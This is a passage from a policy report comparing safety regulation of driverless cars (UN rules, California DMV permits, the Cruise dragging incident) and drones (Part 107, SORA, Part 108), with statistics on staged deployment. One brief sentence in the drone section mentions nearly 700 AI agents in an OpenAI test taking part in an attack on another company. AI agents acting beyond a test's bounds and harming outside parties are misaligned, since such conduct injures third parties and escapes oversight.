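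Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text. The Netherlands suggested regulating AI through another management system, which would cover training data, development, testing and changes to the model. One claimed advantage is that manufacturers would not need a new approval each time they updated a model. However, a new version can behave differently from the one the authority assessed, even if the company's procedures are orderly. The code for autonomous ships, by contrast, calls for another survey after a major software update.

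In September 2026 the UK reported that the UN Regulation contains some requirements with no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions that match no requirement. Where an assessment provision is missing, a company and an authority could agree that a requirement applies but have no agreed way to show that a vehicle meets it. The UK asked whether to keep, align, simplify or remove the assessment section.

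Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group have proposed stricter rules for how vehicles hand control back to a person. The person must be in a physical position to operate the controls, and warnings should grow stronger if the person does not respond. If there is no time for a safe handover, the car should bring itself to a safer state. The car would also have to suspend any entertainment it provides that is allowed only during automated driving. The entertainment rule would not have stopped the safety driver in the Arizona crash from using her own phone, but the stronger warnings might have helped.

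### One text, many authorities

Flexible rules can produce different decisions in different countries. China told the working party that its national regulation follows the draft GTR but adds more detailed provisions. Australia is a member of the 1958 treaty but does not issue type approvals. The same driverless taxi could therefore have to meet detailed national requirements in China, depend on an authority's judgement in Germany and need no federal approval in the United States.

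There are good reasons to accept some of this variation. A fixed test written around today's sensors could exclude a safer design, and countries with such different legal systems would probably not have agreed on a single pass mark. AAMVA (2026), the association of American officials who run driver licensing and vehicle registration, supported the draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

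The guidance document is the main response to uneven practice. It gives explanations and examples of evidence but adds no duties. Officials have also set up an implementation workshop, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan, where authorities can compare how they interpret the rules. The workshop will run until November 2028 and can propose amendments.

The guidance may arrive slightly too late for the first applicants. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the guidance for possible adoption in March 2027, but the UN Regulation could take effect on 30 January. Authorities can consult the drafts in the meantime, though they may give different weight to a text that is not final.

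The rules are also unfinished. A second drafting group is due to first meet in The Hague in December 2026. Its work includes remote assistance, end-to-end AI and the thresholds for system updates, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029. Authorities may therefore be approving vehicles for up to two years before governments agree on when an update changes a system enough to need reassessment.

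## California's mileage steps for driverless vehicles

California requires a company to drive a fixed number of test miles before it may remove the driver from its vehicles, and again before it may open a driverless taxi service to the public. The UN rules set no such number. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits, under rules that received final approval on 28 April 2026. No other American state requires a fixed number of test miles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The DMV also requires a safety case and keeps wide discretion, so a company can complete every mile and still not get a permit.

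### The three permits

The first permit lets a company test its vehicles with a trained driver in the driver's seat. The driver must monitor the road, the vehicle and the software, and be able to take over immediately. California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of the testing rules, requires drivers to have three years with a licence, no at-fault injury crash in that time and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years.

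The second permit covers testing with nobody in the driver's seat. The third covers deployment, which includes selling or leasing the vehicles and charging for rides. Companies may not charge passengers during testing.

| | Light vehicle | Low-speed vehicle, such as a campus shuttle | Heavy vehicle, over 10,000 lb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test miles with a safety driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
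| Test miles without a driver, before deployment | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Test miles before a later extension of the deployment permit | 25,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

A car that still needs a person ready to take over skips the middle step. Its manufacturer can apply for deployment after 50,000 miles with a driver.

The miles count across a company's whole fleet, so 25 cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile step in 20 days. Light vehicles must drive the miles on California's public roads, because the DMV considers places such as San Francisco unusually complex. Truck makers can drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if they file the reports California would require. This helps companies that have been testing in Texas, since California did not allow heavy driverless vehicles before April.

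A company must also drive the miles "throughout" the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate, but California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the adopted text for the third permit, does not set how many miles it must drive in each condition. A company that wants to serve a whole city could drive 49,000 miles on quiet streets and 1,000 downtown at night, unless the DMV noticed the imbalance and objected.

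### A minimum distance without a pass mark

The minimum is based only on miles driven, so a fleet that struck ten parked cars in 50,000 miles would still meet it. The application must include the crash reports the company sent to the federal regulator, NHTSA, over the past year, along with records of hard braking and of certain failures. The DMV decides how to weigh these records, and the rules set no maximum number of crashes, hard-braking events or these failures.

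According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the agency took the 50,000-mile figure from the testing data of companies it had already approved for driverless testing, and the 500,000-mile figure from truck testing in other states. The DMV regards meeting the minimum as showing "sufficient experience to apply" and promises not to rely on it alone.

The number is therefore based on what earlier applicants had done, not on the risk of a crash, and 50,000 miles is far too short a distance to measure how often a vehicle seriously injures people. The requirement still keeps out companies with almost no experience on public roads, and it makes every driverless taxi company operate for some time with a human supervisor on board.

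### Extending a permit

After deployment, a company must apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours

A taxi company with a permit for daytime service would need 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case before it could run at night. Deployment therefore continues in stages even after the third permit.

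The list does not include enlarging the fleet or installing a new version of the driving software. A company could therefore expand from 100 taxis to 2,000, in the same area and hours, without a new DMV application. If each taxi drove 100 miles a day and a fault injured someone once every million miles, injuries would go from about one every 100 days to about one every five days. California's rules on software updates are less strict than those in the code for autonomous ships.

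For now, California also limits the kinds of work that heavy vehicles may do. They may not carry oversize loads, bulk liquids or hazardous loads that need a warning placard, and moving companies may not use them. They also may not carry passengers, except in small buses that public bodies or universities run or help run. The DMV says it may revisit these limits as the technology develops.

### The safety case

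For each permit, the company must describe a safety case much like the one in the UN rules. It must cover five subjects: safety when a component fails, safety when everything works as designed, risks particular to AI, cybersecurity, and daily operation. The DMV lists 14 elements, including how remote staff assist the vehicle, how the company prevents misuse, and what happens after a crash.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) acknowledges that no single safety standard covers automated driving. Companies choose their own standards and explain how they applied them. They submit a description of their evidence instead of the evidence itself, which the DMV expects to be long and technical. The DMV can ask for more and bring in outside experts, who must keep the material confidential. An expert who sees only the description could spot a missing argument but might not notice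 that a well-described test was badly run.

The DMV originally wanted companies to send it a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. It dropped the idea after commenters called "material" unclear and the work burdensome. A company now has to describe its safety case when it submits an application or when the DMV asks. Deployment permits have no expiry date, so the description on file for a taxi service that never changes its area or hours could be years old.

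The regime combines different kinds of rules. The mileage requirement is prescriptive, one of the 14 elements is a safety management system, and the final decision depends on a goal. The DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the rules do not define unreasonable risk.

The regime is also more precautionary than the EU's rule for AI trials, because the DMV's silence never counts as approval. The DMV has set itself no deadline for its final decision on a testing permit, and it must give the public 30 days' notice before approving a driverless deployment. A company can demand a hearing if the DMV refuses, but the DMV's director or staff may conduct it.

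Congress could upset this balance with the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that, according to Sidley, would bar states from restricting the introduction of an automated driving system if its manufacturer has developed a safety case. If a court read that literally, California could no longer require the test miles and might not be able to reject a weak safety case. On the other side, the California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, vowed legal action against the new rules.

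### What companies have to report

California used to collect reports of "disengagements", meaning each time a test vehicle left autonomous mode. The DMV concluded that these figures, which included routine and precautionary takeovers, gave little insight into safety. Companies opposed any expansion of the reports. Companies now report a takeover only when a driver responds to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably.

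The old count was a poor measure, partly because it made a company with cautious test drivers look worse than one with reckless drivers. But the new definition may leave out useful cases. If the software misjudges a cyclist's speed and the driver brakes in time, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. California has therefore given up the kind of record that the seafarers' unions wanted for autonomous ships. Reports of hard braking may capture some of the missing cases.

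Companies report immobilisations of driverless vehicles, in which a vehicle stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue unless someone retrieves it or takes control. The stopped vehicle may block an ambulance even if it injures nobody. The DMV began hearing of such stops in 2021 and 2022, and NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 into those at Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company.

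Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a vehicle appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. This gives the DMV information that originates with police rather than the manufacturer.

### Emergency orders and restrictions

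Light driverless vehicles must have a telephone line for emergency services, which staff must answer within 30 seconds. An emergency official can also order vehicles out of an area, for example around a burning building. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. An inspector can check this against a log, but the limit applies only to sending the instruction, so a taxi stuck in traffic beside the fire could take much longer to get out.

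The DMV can respond to a problem by restricting a service instead of closing it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The deployment rules also let the DMV shorten operating hours or require a person in the vehicle again. The DMV lifts the restriction once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the cause.

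These intermediate steps matter because a regulator that can only shut down a business may hesitate to do so. If taxis in one district keep stopping in front of fire engines, the DMV can exclude them from that district and leave the rest of the service running.

The DMV must usually give 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit. It can act immediately if the vehicles pose an "imminent hazard", which it defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. It can also suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information. The DMV used this same ground against Cruise under the earlier rules.

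### The Public Utilities Commission

A company that wants to carry taxi passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport. Covington notes that the new DMV rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged.

One of the two bodies can loosen limits on a company while the other tightens them. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

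### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the taxi over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

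A human driver caused the first impact, and even a careful driver in the taxi's place might have hit the pedestrian. But a careful driver would probably have checked where she was before moving again, so the taxi's failure to do so was the main evidence against Cruise's system.

Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended with the first stop, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing what happened, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it. Staff who knew about the dragging did not point it out. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and then obtained the full recording.

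On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November.

The financial penalties came later and were small, totaling about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the Public Utilities Commission $112,500, agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the taxi business.

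General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The suspension was probably not the only cause, but it took Cruise out of its main market while Waymo kept growing. The fines would matter little to a company that can afford to lose billions.

### Why mileage would not have stopped Cruise

The minimum distances did not exist in 2023, and they would not have kept Cruise off the road if they had. Cruise reported passing one million driverless miles that February, 20 times the distance now required before deployment. Its cars had not encountered this rare sequence of events often enough for anyone to learn how they would respond.

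The DMV was able to take Cruise's taxis out of service because it had the power to suspend immediately and Cruise had a duty to give it truthful information. The duty alone did not bring out the truth, and the DMV needed a tip from another agency. If every official had relied on Cruise's account, the taxis might have stayed in service with the same fault.

Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can now suspend a company for misleading information in any data report or reply to a request, and for failing to answer a request on time. A reviewer can also use the safety case to ask what the vehicle does after it hits someone. But the rules still require the data recorder to cover only the 30 seconds before a collision. The dragging happened after the impact, so a recorder that met only this minimum would not have captured it. The proposed UN text also covers the seven seconds after a collision.

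### Robotaxis after Cruise

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, became the largest American operator. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Amazon's Zoox began offering free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025, in vehicles without a steering wheel. The law firm Sidley wrote in April 2026 that other states were catching up with California as services expanded.

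The most careful comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo's own researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They compared crashes over the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025 with the number they estimated people would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 96 million miles to June 2025, the reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death was 91 per cent.

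These are strong results, and the earlier set was peer-reviewed. But the most serious crashes are so rare that the 95 per cent confidence interval for their 85 per cent reduction runs from 39 to 99 per cent. There is also too little data to compare deaths alone. The estimates for human drivers come largely from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the researchers had to adjust for the missing crashes.

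The comparison is with human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones, which is a lower standard than the "careful and competent" driver in British law. The figures are also not evidence about other companies' cars, which have different sensors and software.

Crash rates also miss some of the problems driverless cars cause. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stopped at dark traffic lights, blocking streets, and the company suspended its service in the city. A car stopped at a junction does not appear in injury figures, but it can count as an immobilisation under California's new rules.

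## Drones: numerical limits and risk tables

California uses test miles to determine when a company may take its next step. The main US rule for small drones instead limits the drone's weight, speed and height on each flight and requires that the pilot be able to see it. A certified pilot who stays within these limits does not have to prove that the flight is safe. In Europe, an operator who wants to fly outside the standard limits looks up the drone's size and the number of people below in a table, and the result determines how much proof of safety the authority will expect.

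### Part 107

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced the US rule, Part 107, in 2016. It covers drones weighing up to 55 pounds (25 kg). According to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), the rule originally allowed flights only in daylight and within the pilot's line of sight. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) caps speed at 87 knots (100 miles an hour). Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, a guide for pilots, says drones must also fly no higher than 400 feet except near structures, have at least 3 miles of visibility, and stay at least 500 feet below clouds and 2,000 feet to the side of them.

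Most of these limits are easy to enforce. An inspector can weigh the drone, read its speed and height from the flight log, and ask where the pilot was standing, all without knowing anything about the drone's software. A pilot can also tell before take-off whether a flight is legal.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 107* requires a pilot to report, within 10 days, any flight that seriously injures someone, knocks anyone unconscious or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. A pilot who dents a parked car has to report it if the repair costs $900, but doesn't have to report missing a helicopter by 20 feet, which is a much more serious warning.

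The line-of-sight limit forbids many flights that would endanger almost nobody. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* gives the example of disasters, where the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles and a pilot or a chain of observers has to keep the drone in view throughout. Part 107 prohibits a 2-pound drone from surveying 10 miles of empty desert at 30 miles an hour unless someone keeps it in sight. It allows a 50-pound drone to fly at 90 miles an hour as long as its pilot can see it, although that drone would hit the ground with 225 times the energy.

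An operator can ask the FAA to waive the line-of-sight limit and several others. The FAA grants a waiver if it finds that the operator can fly safely under the waiver's terms, so the operator has to make a safety argument that the ordinary rule does not require. The waiver is a goal-based exception to a prescriptive rule. Waivers allow some flights that the rule needlessly bans, but only for one applicant at a time, and Ray (2026) writes in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* that this case-by-case approach greatly limited commercial drone flights.

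The FAA has also loosened the limits for everyone. Its *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) allowed routine flights at night and over people without a waiver, under certain conditions. The agency called this the next step in an "incremental approach" based on demand and on its experience since 2016. This is staged deployment for a whole industry, with each stage requiring new FAA rulemaking. The process is slow, as the first step took about five years and flights beyond the pilot's sight still need a waiver ten years after the original rule took effect.

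### The European risk assessment

The European Union divides drone flights into three categories. The "open" category covers low-risk flights within standard limits. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers. Flights in between fall into the "specific" category, and most of these need an authorisation from a national authority. To get one, an operator can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, adopted SORA version 2.5 in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) and left the previous version in force.

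The method starts from the numerical targets in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025): fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, and fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where aircraft mainly keep themselves apart. Where air traffic control separates them, the target is one collision per billion flight hours. EASA chose these values so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than manned aircraft do. Few operators could fly enough hours to test a drone against these targets, so the method converts the targets into classes that an operator can look up.

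To assess ground risk, the operator maps the planned route, a margin in which the pilot can bring a straying drone back, and a buffer where an out-of-control drone should come down. The operator uses the population density of the densest part of this area, even if the drone crosses it for only a few seconds. A table then gives a risk class from 1 to 10 based on that density and the drone's size and top speed. In most of the table, a tenfold increase in density raises the class by one. The operator can lower the class with precautions such as a parachute, and each one-class reduction should reflect a roughly tenfold cut in risk.

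For air risk, the operator assigns the airspace to one of four classes, from class a, where a drone will hardly ever meet a manned aircraft, to class d, where it often will. The class depends on height, nearby airports, air traffic control and whether the ground below is urban or rural. Flying only at quiet hours can lower the class. If the pilot cannot see the drone, the operator also needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft, and the authority expects better equipment in the higher classes.

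A second table combines the two results into an assurance level from I to VI, called the SAIL. The SAIL sets how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which include trained crew, proper maintenance and a reliable radio link. At level I in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), nine of the objectives require no proof and the other eight apply at low strength. At level VI, all 17 apply at high strength.

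A safeguard's strength is rated on both its quality and the quality of the proof, and the lower of the two ratings counts. For a low level of proof, the operator declares that it has met the objective. For a medium level, it normally has to submit evidence, and for a high level, the authority or a body it designates must verify the claim. An excellent parachute therefore gets only a low rating if the operator's declaration is the only proof.

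### A delivery drone over a suburb

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. Its drone is 2.5 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. The ground-risk table gives a class of 6 for drones of up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second flown over fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. The company can't lower the class by promising to fly slowly, because the table uses the drone's top speed.

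If the drone could not break through the roof of an ordinary house, and most people on the route are indoors, the company can subtract one point for shelter. That leaves a final class of 5, which means level IV in air-risk classes a, b and c. The table below gives the levels for this plan and three variations, all with the same shelter deduction.

| Plan | Final ground risk | Level in air-risk class b | Level in air-risk class c |
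|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb, no parachute | 5 | IV | IV |
| Suburb, parachute of medium strength | 4 | III | IV |
| Suburb, parachute of high strength | 3 | II | IV |
| City centre with 30,000 people per km², no parachute | 6 | V | V |

If the suburb is in air-risk class c, even the best parachute doesn't change the level, because a parachute doesn't prevent a collision with a helicopter. To lower it, the company would also have to reduce the air risk, for example by avoiding the hours when helicopters fly there.

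Moving from level IV to level III would save the company a lot of work. At level IV, EASA should verify the drone's design and issue a report, whereas at level III the national authority may accept a statement from the designer. At levels V and VI, the drone should have a type certificate, as airliners do. A high-strength parachute always needs its own EASA report, so a company cannot use an unverified parachute to reach level II.

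At level IV, four of the 17 objectives in JARUS's table apply at high strength: the operator's competence, its procedures, the outside services it relies on, and a design that can cope with bad weather. Twelve apply at medium strength, and one, designing the essential components to an airworthiness standard, applies at low strength.

The company must also consider where the drone might go if it flew away. The method sets how reliably the company must be able to keep the drone in its area, based on the average population density within 5.4 kilometres of the route, the distance this drone can cover in three minutes at top speed. An open-air festival with 50,000 people within a kilometre of the route would raise this requirement from low to medium at level III. At level IV the requirement would stay low, because the stricter objectives already make a loss of control less likely.

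### How far the tables decide

EASA describes SORA as a set of safety objectives without prescriptive requirements and warns against using it as a checklist. This is only partly convincing, because two inspectors with the same drone, map and airspace class would reach the same level. That leaves much less room for disagreement than the "unreasonable risk" standard for driverless cars. The inspectors could still disagree about whether the company's evidence meets each objective, and the authority can raise the air-risk class if local traffic is heavier than the method assumes.

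The result depends on the accuracy of the map. EASA notes that maps based on census data may treat shops and workplaces as unpopulated, even though they fill up during the day. A delivery company that flies at noon could therefore get too low a class for a route over a shopping centre. Because the result also depends on a table, operators could benefit from adding areas they don't intend to use just to change which surroundings count, and EASA tells them not to do this.

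The method is precautionary, because the operator must have authorisation before the first flight. But it does not require a trial stage, so an operator with good enough evidence can start at full scale. The target of one death per million flight hours also doesn't limit the number of hours flown. A fleet that exactly met the target and flew 5 million hours a year would kill about five people a year.

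### Part 108

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from access-controlled sites (Inside Unmanned Systems, *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*). The weight limit would rise from 55 to 1,320 pounds (AirData, *Part 108*).

The proposal divides approval between the manufacturer and the operator. The manufacturer declares to the FAA that its drone meets technical standards the agency has accepted. The operator applies separately for a permit, or for a certificate if its flights pose more risk. A delivery company could then buy an accepted drone without proving the design again. In Europe, the designer may supply much of the evidence, but JARUS makes the operator responsible for showing that all 17 objectives have been met. The American division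 is simpler for a company with a standard drone, but riskier where neither approval covers a fault, for example if the manufacturer tested its batteries on slow chargers and the operator uses fast ones.

The most disputed part of the proposal would give drones priority over manned aircraft, except those that broadcast their position, and except in busy controlled airspace, during take-offs and landings, and over the most densely populated areas. The pilot of an old crop duster without a transmitter, for example, would have to avoid a drone that is very hard to see. More than half of the comments on the proposal addressed these provisions, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The FAA took further comments on them in early 2026.

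The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. The law gave the FAA until 7 December to issue it, and AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that it was still under review. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* covered an event where Pete Meachum, the transport department's chief of staff, gave one reason for the delay: the department did not want rules so prescriptive that companies could not use new technology in a few years. The head of the delivery company Zipline argued at the same event that uncertainty about the rules drives investors away. Both concerns are reasonable, but while the department decides, Part 107 and its waivers remain in force, and they are more restrictive than anything in the proposal.

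### What a risk table needs

SORA works because a falling drone is a fairly simple hazard. For one thing, the harm can be counted. EASA limits the method to deaths among people not involved in the flight, partly because deaths almost never go unreported. The method leaves out privacy, security and damage to critical infrastructure. These are among the main harms that a software agent can cause, and a company may not discover a data theft for months, if at all.

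Second, the authority knows roughly how many people are exposed, because it can check on a map who lives under a flight path. There is no similar way to tell whom an agent with internet access might affect. Before July 2026, a risk assessment for OpenAI's cybersecurity test would probably not have listed Hugging Face's staff and users as people at risk.

Third, physics limits what a drone can do. The suburban drone can't fly faster than 30 metres per second, and it falls when its battery is empty. But an AI agent can act on another continent within a second, and a company can start 1,000 copies as easily as one. Those copies may share a fault. When an operator flies several drones together, as in a light show, JARUS recommends a special check for faults that could affect several of them at once. Agents would normally run in groups like this.

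The method also assumes that a drone flies away in a random direction, so it uses the average population nearby instead of the population of the densest spot. This is sensible for a drone with a broken radio link, but it would be a bad assumption for an agent that is still pursuing a goal, since nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on the same company.

A developer can impose some of the missing limits. Suppose the retailer's refund agent can pay only existing customers, up to £200 per claim and 1,000 claims a day. The retailer then knows before launch that the agent can wrongly pay out at most £200,000 a day. A regulator could build a table from such figures, with the payment limit in place of the drone's speed and the number of customers in place of the population density. If the retailer later gave the agent a web browser and an email account, the table would no longer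 cover everything the agent could do.

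## How much a trial stage can prove

An AI system must handle a set number of prescriptions in Utah, or drive a set number of miles in California, before it can move to its next stage. A stage with no failures puts an easily calculated upper limit on how often the system fails. For rare and serious failures, that limit is usually too high to justify a large next step, so the decision depends heavily on what people knew about the system before the trial.

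### The 3/n limit

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, and one use doesn't affect another. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. If a trial has no failures, statisticians by convention rule out any value of p that would have produced that result less than 5 per cent of the time.

After n uses without a failure, the highest failure rate p that cannot be ruled out at 95 per cent confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so this upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

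| Stage without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 250 prescriptions | 1.2%, or one in 83 |
| 50,000 miles | One per 16,700 miles |
| 500,000 miles | One per 167,000 miles |

These figures are upper limits on the failure rate rather than estimates of it. A system that handles 250 prescription renewals without a serious error may well have a true error rate of zero, but a system with an error rate of 1.2 per cent would still pass the stage one time in 20. After 50,000 test miles without a failure, a fleet of 100 taxis that each drove 100 miles a day could still have a failure every 40 hours on average.

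The upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n after one failure in n cases and 6.3/n after two. One serious error in 250 prescriptions therefore raises the limit from 1.2 to 1.9 per cent. If the reviewing doctors notice only half of the serious errors, finding none in 250 prescriptions rules out only rates above 2.4 per cent.

A developer can also invalidate the calculation by restarting the count after each failure. A system with a 1.2 per cent error rate has a 5 per cent chance of completing 250 uses without an error in one attempt, but about a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. A rule that requires an error-free run should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the developer report all of them.

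### Deaths and injuries on the road

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on the roads, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate is about 3/n. Bringing that limit down to the 2013 rate would take 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death.

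In 2016, the most experienced developer of self-driving cars had logged about 1.3 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. The American traffic death rate has since risen, to 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, which cuts the required distance to about 250 million miles.

Injuries are more common, so a developer can learn about them sooner. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives about 3.9 million miles without an injury, which is still 78 times California's minimum for a light vehicle.

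Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that self-driving cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are slightly better would take much longer, because two similar rates are hard to tell apart. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

### The size of the next stage

The limit on the failure rate also sets a limit on the expected number of failures in the next stage. If a stage of n uses had no failures and the next stage has g times as many uses, the expected number of failures could be as high as 3/n × gn, or 3g. Because n cancels out, a tenfold increase in uses could bring about 30 failures whether the clean stage had 250 uses or 250,000.

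*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates a language model's failure probability by running the same prompts many times, then multiplies that probability by the expected number of queries to predict the number of failures. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in predicted failures.

A developer might object that the 95 per cent limit is too pessimistic, so the last column below uses a much lower rate, 0.7/n, at which a system would have had an even chance of getting through the first stage without a failure.

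| Size of next stage | Expected failures at the 95% limit | Expected failures at the milder rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the clean stage | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| The same | 3 | 0.7 |
| Twice as large | 6 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 30 | 7 |
| 100 times | 300 | 70 |

A longer clean record makes each use safer but does not justify making the next stage a larger multiple of earlier use. A developer that follows a million clean uses with a stage of 10 million risks the same 30 failures as one that follows 250 with a stage of 2,500, although each use in the larger stage carries far less risk. Smaller multiples require more stages. Starting from 250 clean uses, a developer needs 12 more stages to reach a total of a million uses if each stage equals all earlier use combined, but only four if each is ten times as large.

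### Severity, reversibility and time to notice

A regulator can choose g by dividing the number of failures it would tolerate in the next stage by three. Suppose a retailer's refund agent sometimes refuses a valid claim. Staff can correct this with a payment and an apology, so the regulator might tolerate 30 such refusals, which allows a tenfold step.

For an error that kills someone, the regulator might accept at most 0.1 expected deaths in the next stage. That stage could then be only one thirtieth the size of the stage completed without such an error, so the service could barely grow based on its trial record alone. The regulator would need other evidence of safety before it allowed a larger stage.

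Being able to reverse or stop the harm helps only if someone notices it in time. Suppose a service issues 250 prescriptions without a serious error, then 2,500 more at 25 a day. If its error rate were at the upper 95 per cent limit, it would make 0.3 serious errors a day, or 30 in total. If a pharmacist spotted the first error within three days and the regulator then stopped the service, the total would be about two. If the harm took 90 days to appear, the total would be about 28.

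How much expansion is tolerable at each stage depends on the pace of use as well as the amount. If a company ran 2,500 software agents in an hour, nobody would have time to act on the first failure. A cap on daily use would give supervisors some time to respond.

### What earlier evidence can add

The 3/n limit is based only on the trial results, but Bayesian inference also uses what people knew beforehand. An assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These initial probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them as evidence arrives. But few assessors can justify a probability for every possible rate, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may be too optimistic.

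Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only one or two defensible statements about the prior, and the calculation uses the worst-case prior consistent with those statements.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses this method to decide how fast to expand a fleet. In the simplest case, the assessor states only the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause an accident.

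Suppose the assessor puts the probability that a system is perfect at 82 per cent. Out of 1,000 such systems, 820 would be perfect and 180 faulty. If the next stage is the same size as the first, the worst case is a failure rate that gives each faulty system a 47.5 per cent chance of completing the first stage without a failure. At a higher rate, the first stage would expose more of the faulty systems, and at a lower rate, fewer of them would fail in the next stage.

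About 86 of the faulty systems would therefore pass along with the 820 perfect ones, and about 45 of those 86 would fail in the next stage. Since 45 is 5 per cent of the 906 systems that passed, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that a system that passed the first stage will get through the second without a failure.

The table gives the prior confidence that Bishop and colleagues calculate for other steps.

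| Size of next stage, compared with all past use | Needed for 90% confidence of no failure | Needed for 95% | Needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

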